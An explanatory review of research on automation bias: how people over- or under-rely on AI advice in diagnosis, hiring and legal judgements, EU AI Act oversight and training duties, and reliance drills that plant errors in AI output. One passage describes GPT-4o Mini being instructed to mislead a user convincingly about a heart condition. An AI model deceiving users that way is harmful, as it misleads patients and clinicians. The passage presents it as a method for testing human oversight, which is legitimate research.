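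The chatbot therefore helped on balance, especially students who had started with poor rankings. Some of that improvement may have come from taking a second look, since people who do unusually badly at first tend to do better next time. Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers were better as a result. The lecture may have reduced the number of students who were misled, but there is no way to know without a comparison group that missed it.

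Doctors trained in AI still seem to have room for improvement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of them flawed. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

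In Skitka's flight task, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive and had no effect. The traffic light, by contrast, varied from case to case, so doctors could use it to decide which cases needed more effort. This may explain why it worked, although the trial tested the light and the benchmark figure only together. The light is also automated advice, so if the three models make the same error as ChatGPT, a green light will make the wrong recommendation more convincing.

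A course leaves so much of the bias in place partly because checking takes effort. Sánchez suggests that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In the formula for the value of a check, a course on language models may raise a doctor's estimate of p, the chance that the advice is wrong, but it does little to raise d, the chance of finding the error, which depends mostly on medical knowledge.

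### More scepticism or better judgement

Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. A course that made such doctors more sceptical of AI advice could worsen their performance.

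An invented example shows how to tell the difference. A doctor's first opinion differs from the AI's in 100 cases, of which the AI is right in 70 and the doctor in 30. Before any course, the doctor switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. One course only warns that AI makes mistakes, while another gives practice in recognising them.

| | Before | After the warning | After practice |
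|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is right (70 cases) | 56 | 42 | 53 |
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong (30 cases) | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| Accepts the AI's answer, total | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct final answers | 62 | 54 | 76 |

Both courses reduce acceptance from 80 cases to 60. An evaluator who tested the warned doctor only on wrong advice would report a one-quarter fall in over-reliance and call the course a success, but the doctor now gets eight more cases wrong. After the warning, the doctor rejects advice more often but is no better at choosing which advice to reject.

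If the AI is right in a share q of disagreements, and a course lowers acceptance by x on right and wrong advice alike, the share of correct answers changes by

x × (1 − 2q)

In the example, x is 0.2 and q is 0.7, so accuracy falls by eight percentage points. General scepticism raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

Experiments with many planted errors can easily create that condition. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, that the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, and that one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If the AI is wrong in half the cases in an experiment, as it was for the misled doctors in Pakistan, it is right in only 25% of disagreements. If it is wrong in one case in 20 at work, it is right in 86% of disagreements there. The same 20-point fall in acceptance of the AI's advice would raise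 accuracy on those disagreements by ten points in the experiment but lower it by about 15 points at work.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) adds over-reliance and under-reliance to get total inappropriate reliance, counting only cases in which a user's first judgement differs from the AI's. Leaving out the agreements makes sense, because accepting advice that matches one's own opinion reveals little about reliance. Over-reliance and under-reliance still need to be reported separately if one does more harm than the other.

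### What short lessons changed

In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, the warning about system errors increased checking, but it is less clear whether it improved people's choice of applicants. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to select five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one.

One group read only how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The third read that European data-protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

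| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed applicant pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

None of the differences in correct choices was statistically significant. Everyone did well, so there was little room for improvement and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages for the first job also chose better (a correlation of 0.49). If checking caused the better choices, opening seven extra pages would lead to about 0.25 more correctly chosen applicants on average. The warned group's advantage was close to that, at 0.29, but with about 30 people in each group, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

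The results for the second job were less encouraging. The only reliable increase was in checking transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the evidence of the planted errors was elsewhere. The instruction told people to check all relevant information without telling them which information was relevant.

The number of correct choices can't show whether the warned participants rejected more wrong advice or just more advice. Participants had exactly five places to fill, and they lost a point for accepting an overrated applicant or for dropping a suitable one whom the dashboard had rated correctly. Someone who avoided one mistake of the first kind but made one more of the second would have the same score.

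The warned group also rated its own decisions higher than the group with basic instructions did (4.26 versus 3.72 out of 5). Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, so the rating partly reflects their effort. The text on responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not reliably change their choices.

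The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) addressed the opposite problem, relying too little on AI. People who overestimated their own competence tended to do this, and they performed much worse as a result. The tutorial gave participants feedback on their performance and explained how the correct answers differed from their mistakes. Their self-assessments became significantly more accurate. Their under-reliance also fell somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount. These people needed to accept more correct advice, and a general warning about AI might have made their under-reliance worse.

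*Knowing About Knowing* also describes an earlier lesson on machine learning that reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but did not change how much weaker performers relied on the AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that AI-literacy lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics. This may be because a lesson can give everyone reasons to doubt AI advice, but only people who know the subject can tell which answers to doubt. Even for the high performers, a fall in over-reliance does not show that they used advice better overall, because they may also have rejected more correct advice.

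If this explanation is correct, the people who most need protection from wrong advice will benefit least from a general lesson on how AI systems fail. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study would need to get better at reading mammograms, and such a lesson can't replace that skill.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In another approach, the software makes people give their own answer before it displays the advice, rather than asking them to remain sceptical. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

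Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps, known as forcing functions: deciding before seeing the advice, waiting for it to appear, and choosing whether to request it. In their experiment, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, though they did not eliminate it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* that users gave the worst ratings to the steps that worked best. Such steps are therefore hard to keep in place if users can turn them off. *Does More Advice Help?* adds that forcing functions can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, so some of the benefit may come from rejecting advice in general.

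Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of judging guilt before seeing an AI system's advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

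About half the participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) before seeing the AI's rating, which they could then confirm or change. The others saw and responded to the AI's rating before giving their own judgement. The table shows the results for the third case. The last row follows from the two above it, since there were only three possible answers.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
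|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgement, with the AI's rating off the screen | 49 of 74 (66%) | 28 of 76 (37%) |
| Right when they confirmed or changed the AI's rating | 32 of 74 (43%) | 26 of 76 (34%) |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 10 of 74 (14%) | 15 of 76 (20%) |
| Chose "medium" when they answered the AI | 32 of 74 (43%) | 35 of 76 (46%) |

People who judged first did much better than the other group until they saw the wrong rating. Their number of right answers then dropped from 49 to 32, and their remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

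Few participants in either group accepted the AI's rating. Many more settled on "medium", which was also wrong. Counting only acceptances would have shown little automation bias and missed most of the harm.

The participants would have done better to reread the witness statements in this case, which all pointed the same way, than to average the AI's conclusion with their own. Still, compromising is not obviously irrational. The AI was right in two of the three cases, and about two-thirds of the people who judged the third case without its help were right. When two independent, equally reliable sources disagree, each is equally likely to be correct, and "medium" describes that situation well.

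The second experiment was larger, with 260 people and nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings. Agudo and colleagues also removed the more ambiguous statements so that the right verdict was obvious. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses suggested innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses suggested guilt, the averages were 80 and 71.

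Judging first again failed to protect people's decisions once they could see the AI's rating. Of those who judged first, 31% were right in all three misleading cases, compared with 30% of the others. About 21% of those who judged first accepted at least one wrong rating, compared with about 24% of the others. Judging first may have modestly increased the share who were right in all three cases, but an increase of more than about 13 percentage points is unlikely.

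For cases in which the AI was right, Agudo and colleagues compared only the judgements that people made when the AI's rating was not on the screen. In the first experiment, 63% of those who had already seen the AI's ratings judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. The larger experiment found no reliable difference. Neither comparison shows whether people who have committed to an answer become more likely to reject correct advice that contradicts it.

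The results for judging first are therefore mixed. Besides Buçinca's experiment, Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. The experiments differed in their tasks, response scales and final step. In Agudo's experiments, people finished by confirming or changing the AI's rating, so they started from the AI's answer even when they had just given their own. It seems worth testing software that instead keeps the person's answer on the screen and prompts them to identify which piece of evidence justifies changing it.

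Users who receive advice as text can also compromise by combining it with their own answer. Ashktorab's team asked 34 people to write customer-support answers from a reference document with help from a language model, whose suggestions sometimes contained invented information. Forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the invented information. Some users wrote a correct answer and then appended the model's text, even when the two conflicted. Ashktorab's team considers this a potential drawback of forcing functions when the model is wrong. Checking only whether the user's own answer survived would have missed the problem.

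Judging first might help more with omission errors. A radiologist who reads a mammogram before any marks appear has to search the whole image, and anything found by then is already on record. Readers in the eye-tracking study might have come closer to their unaided sensitivity of 71% on the cancers that the AI missed if they had judged first, but none of these experiments tested that. Reading every image unaided takes time, which matters in screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

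Regularly judging cases without AI might also counter the loss of skill that can follow its introduction. In a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unaided procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, although changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. If lack of practice was the cause, a clinic could have doctors judge a sample of cases before seeing the AI's advice, which would add time only to those cases.

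Recording doctors' first answers would also help the clinic evaluate its training. The clinic could identify cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, find out later which was right, and count both the good advice that doctors rejected and the bad advice they accepted.

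## Training duties in the EU AI Act, and drills that test whether training has worked

Under the EU's AI Act, a European clinic that uses AI to help diagnose patients may soon have a legal duty to train the people who oversee the system. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in medical devices, hiring and asylum decisions. The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their work.

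| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with looser wording since July 2026 |
| 14(4)(b) | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply the system so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
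| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What changed in 2026

Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It adds that organisations do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reasons are that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and were a burden, particularly for smaller firms. An employer can now probably comply by running a suitable course, even if staff learn nothing from it.

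The wording of the other two duties has not changed. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no amendment, and Article 26(2), as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, still requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support" as well. But the EU postponed both duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin called this delay the most consequential change. According to the recitals of the signed text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

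Some deployers will have even longer to comply, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore use an older system for years without having to meet Article 26. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Act also leaves out many of the operators whose errors psychologists have studied most closely. It does not cover military systems such as Patriot. AI in aircraft comes under aviation law, and the EU only has to take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes new aviation rules, and those requirements do not include the deployer's training duty in Article 26.

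### A duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) concerns people's ability "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. Article 14 does not specify how to reduce the bias or how much of it may remain.

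Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because students in Skitka's study still followed 43% of the wrong directives just after a briefing on it. The European Parliament had gone further in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, which called for oversight based on appropriate training to "overcome" the bias. The recitals of the final Act contain no such passage.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or on only one of the right ones. The bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and its causes include motivation and how work is organised, as well as the system's design. A provider can warn about the bias in its manual but cannot give overworked caseworkers more time to check the system's recommendations.

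Enforcement would be difficult too. Suppose a recruiter approves an AI recommendation to reject an applicant. To prove automation bias, a regulator would have to know what the recruiter would have decided without the recommendation, and there may be no correct decision to compare the rejection with. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also calls it an open challenge to define when overseers recognise automation bias.

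The critics may be reading the provision too narrowly. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. Together with the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers, this could make a course inadequate if it leaves people aware of the bias but unable to catch errors. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two trained people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control. An auditor can check the records for two separate confirmations more easily than they can check for awareness.

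Official guidance could settle which reading is right. The Commission has to write guidelines on Article 14, and the 2026 regulation requires them for Article 26 too. That regulation sets no deadline for these guidelines, though it sets one of August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have to do more than mention the bias.

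### What training can add to oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
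- Self-control: the overseer can choose that action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Training mainly helps with epistemic access, because it can teach people how the system fails, what its output means and how to intervene. It cannot fix a broken stop button or give a junior employee the authority to overrule the system. It also cannot do much about a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, an example Sterz and colleagues give of lost self-control. They mention training as a way to improve oversight, but add that its benefits seem inconsistent.

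This list also suggests what an employer should look at when a course fails. If staff know how to spot an error but miss it at the end of a long shift, another lesson on how the system works is unlikely to help.

### Planting errors in AI advice

An employer can test whether staff catch errors by planting some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes discreetly altering the advice an AI system gives and recording whether the user notices. This makes a missed error easier to prove, because the employer knows that the advice was wrong. The Act does not require such drills, but a deployer could use the results as evidence that its overseers are competent.

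An investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct a language model to make a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which disorder produces a particular heart sound. GPT-4o Mini usually chose the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When instructed to mislead the user convincingly, it named a narrowed valve instead and gave a short false explanation.

A drill is a poor test of over-reliance if the planted error is so obvious that everyone catches it, or so subtle that people miss it for lack of knowledge. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, so the employer also needs to know how well people do without AI. Suppose that doctors answer 90% of questions correctly without AI but catch only 60% of the errors planted in AI answers to the same questions. The 30-point gap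 suggests over-reliance. The 10% they get wrong on their own probably reflects gaps in their knowledge, which a course on automation bias would not fill.

### How often, and at what risk

Hunter and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic where AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and suggest planting an error in perhaps one email in 1,000. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day for 220 days a year would then face 11 drills a year. If the doctor caught eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying catch rate would be 39% to 94%, far too wide to judge an individual. A hundred such doctors would face 1,100 drills a year, enough to estimate the clinic's overall rate to within about three percentage points if the results were independent.

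More frequent drills would give better estimates but would also change the behaviour that the employer wants to measure. If one draft in 1,000 contains a genuine error and the clinic plants errors in another one in 1,000, the chance that a draft is wrong doubles. If it plants them in one in 20, that chance rises about fiftyfold, to roughly 5%, and doctors will have good reason to check more carefully. The clinic may want this, since the extra checking should also catch genuine errors. But it takes time, and the catch rate may fall once the drills stop.

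Drills also give operators a personal reason to check automated recommendations, because a doctor who misses a planted error, for example, hears about it the same day.

Drills are most realistic when they interrupt normal work without notice, but that is also when a planted error can do the most harm. In the email example, the software would prevent doctors from sending anything during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a message was urgent. Where emergencies are common, a manager could secretly schedule drills for quiet periods. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where only a separate training environment would be safe enough. Even if the email is blocked, a doctor who has read a false statement about a drug may remember it when treating someone else. The clinic should therefore correct the statement promptly, even if the doctor seems to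 have ignored it.

Hunter and colleagues recommend giving people who miss errors a simple warning first, then a course in techniques such as checklists and guided reflection if they keep missing them. If many people fail, the employer should look at the system and how the work is organised, and may have to stop using the AI. Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills could make staff anxious, push them towards unmonitored AI tools or lead them to distrust good advice. They recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose and the right lesson to draw.

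A debriefing may not be enough to prevent excessive distrust, so the clinic should also count the correct drafts that doctors discard. Tying pay or promotion to the results would be unwise, because individual scores are very imprecise and because rejecting every draft would become the safest way for doctors to keep their jobs.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have used a similar method for more than two decades. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, then learns from a message that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it. The screener can look at the X-ray image again without the added picture, in case the bag contains a real threat.

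This is safer than planting errors in medical advice, because a missed picture puts nothing dangerous on the aircraft. But it is harder to make realistic, since a gun that overlaps the edge of a suitcase looks false. Screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly may also learn to recognise the pictures instead of the weapons. The catch rate can also rise simply because screeners flag more bags, so an airport has to track how many harmless bags they flag.

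The basic version tests unaided search, not automation bias. An airport whose software already marks suspicious objects could test for omission errors by projecting a threat without a mark, and for commission errors by marking a harmless object.

Projecting fictional threats probably improves detection as well as measuring it, because it makes targets less rare. In a laboratory search task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. (Later experiments disagreed about how many of these misses were just hasty key presses.) If an airport projects a threat into every hundredth bag, targets are still about as rare as they were when people missed 30% of them in the laboratory, but screeners may do much better than if they almost never saw one.

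Real threats are so rare that it is difficult to show that screeners then catch more of them. If one bag in a million contained a bomb and screeners saw a picture of a bomb projected into one bag in 100, fictional bombs would outnumber real ones by 10,000 to one. A better score on the fictional ones might only show that screeners had learned to recognize the pictures. An airport could check by sending testers with dummy weapons through checkpoints that project threats and checkpoints that do not, then comparing how many weapons screeners catch at each.

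### Evidence that drills change behaviour

Hunter and colleagues model reliance drills on simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails, but the evidence from these exercises is discouraging. In a 2022 study they cite, Daniele Lain and colleagues ran such an exercise for 15 months with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Employees who were sent straight to a training page after falling for a fake email did not become more resistant, and may have become easier to fool.

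Reliance drills have a somewhat better basis in the Berlin experiments, where experiencing an aid's wrong diagnosis made students check more. But Hunter and colleagues report no data on the drills. They propose a trial in which at least 150 medical students answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors and feedback on them. Comparing the two groups with advice would show whether the drill reduced over-reliance and whether it lowered overall scores by making students too sceptical. The trial would not show whether any effect lasted beyond the hour.

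The case for using drills to evaluate a course is stronger. Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues evaluated airport screeners' training this way in 2007, and reported that screeners who had practised on a computer-based course detected more projected threats at work. Detection at work is better evidence than a quiz result, although the course taught screeners how to recognise threats in X-ray images rather than how to question a machine.

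A clinic could do the same with a course on AI advice. It would randomly assign half its doctors to take the course in January and the rest in July, and run drills for both groups in between. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, it would need about 152 planted errors in each group. At 11 drills per doctor per year, that would take about 28 doctors in each group over six months. Some doctors are consistently more careful than others, so a real trial would need somewhat more doctors.
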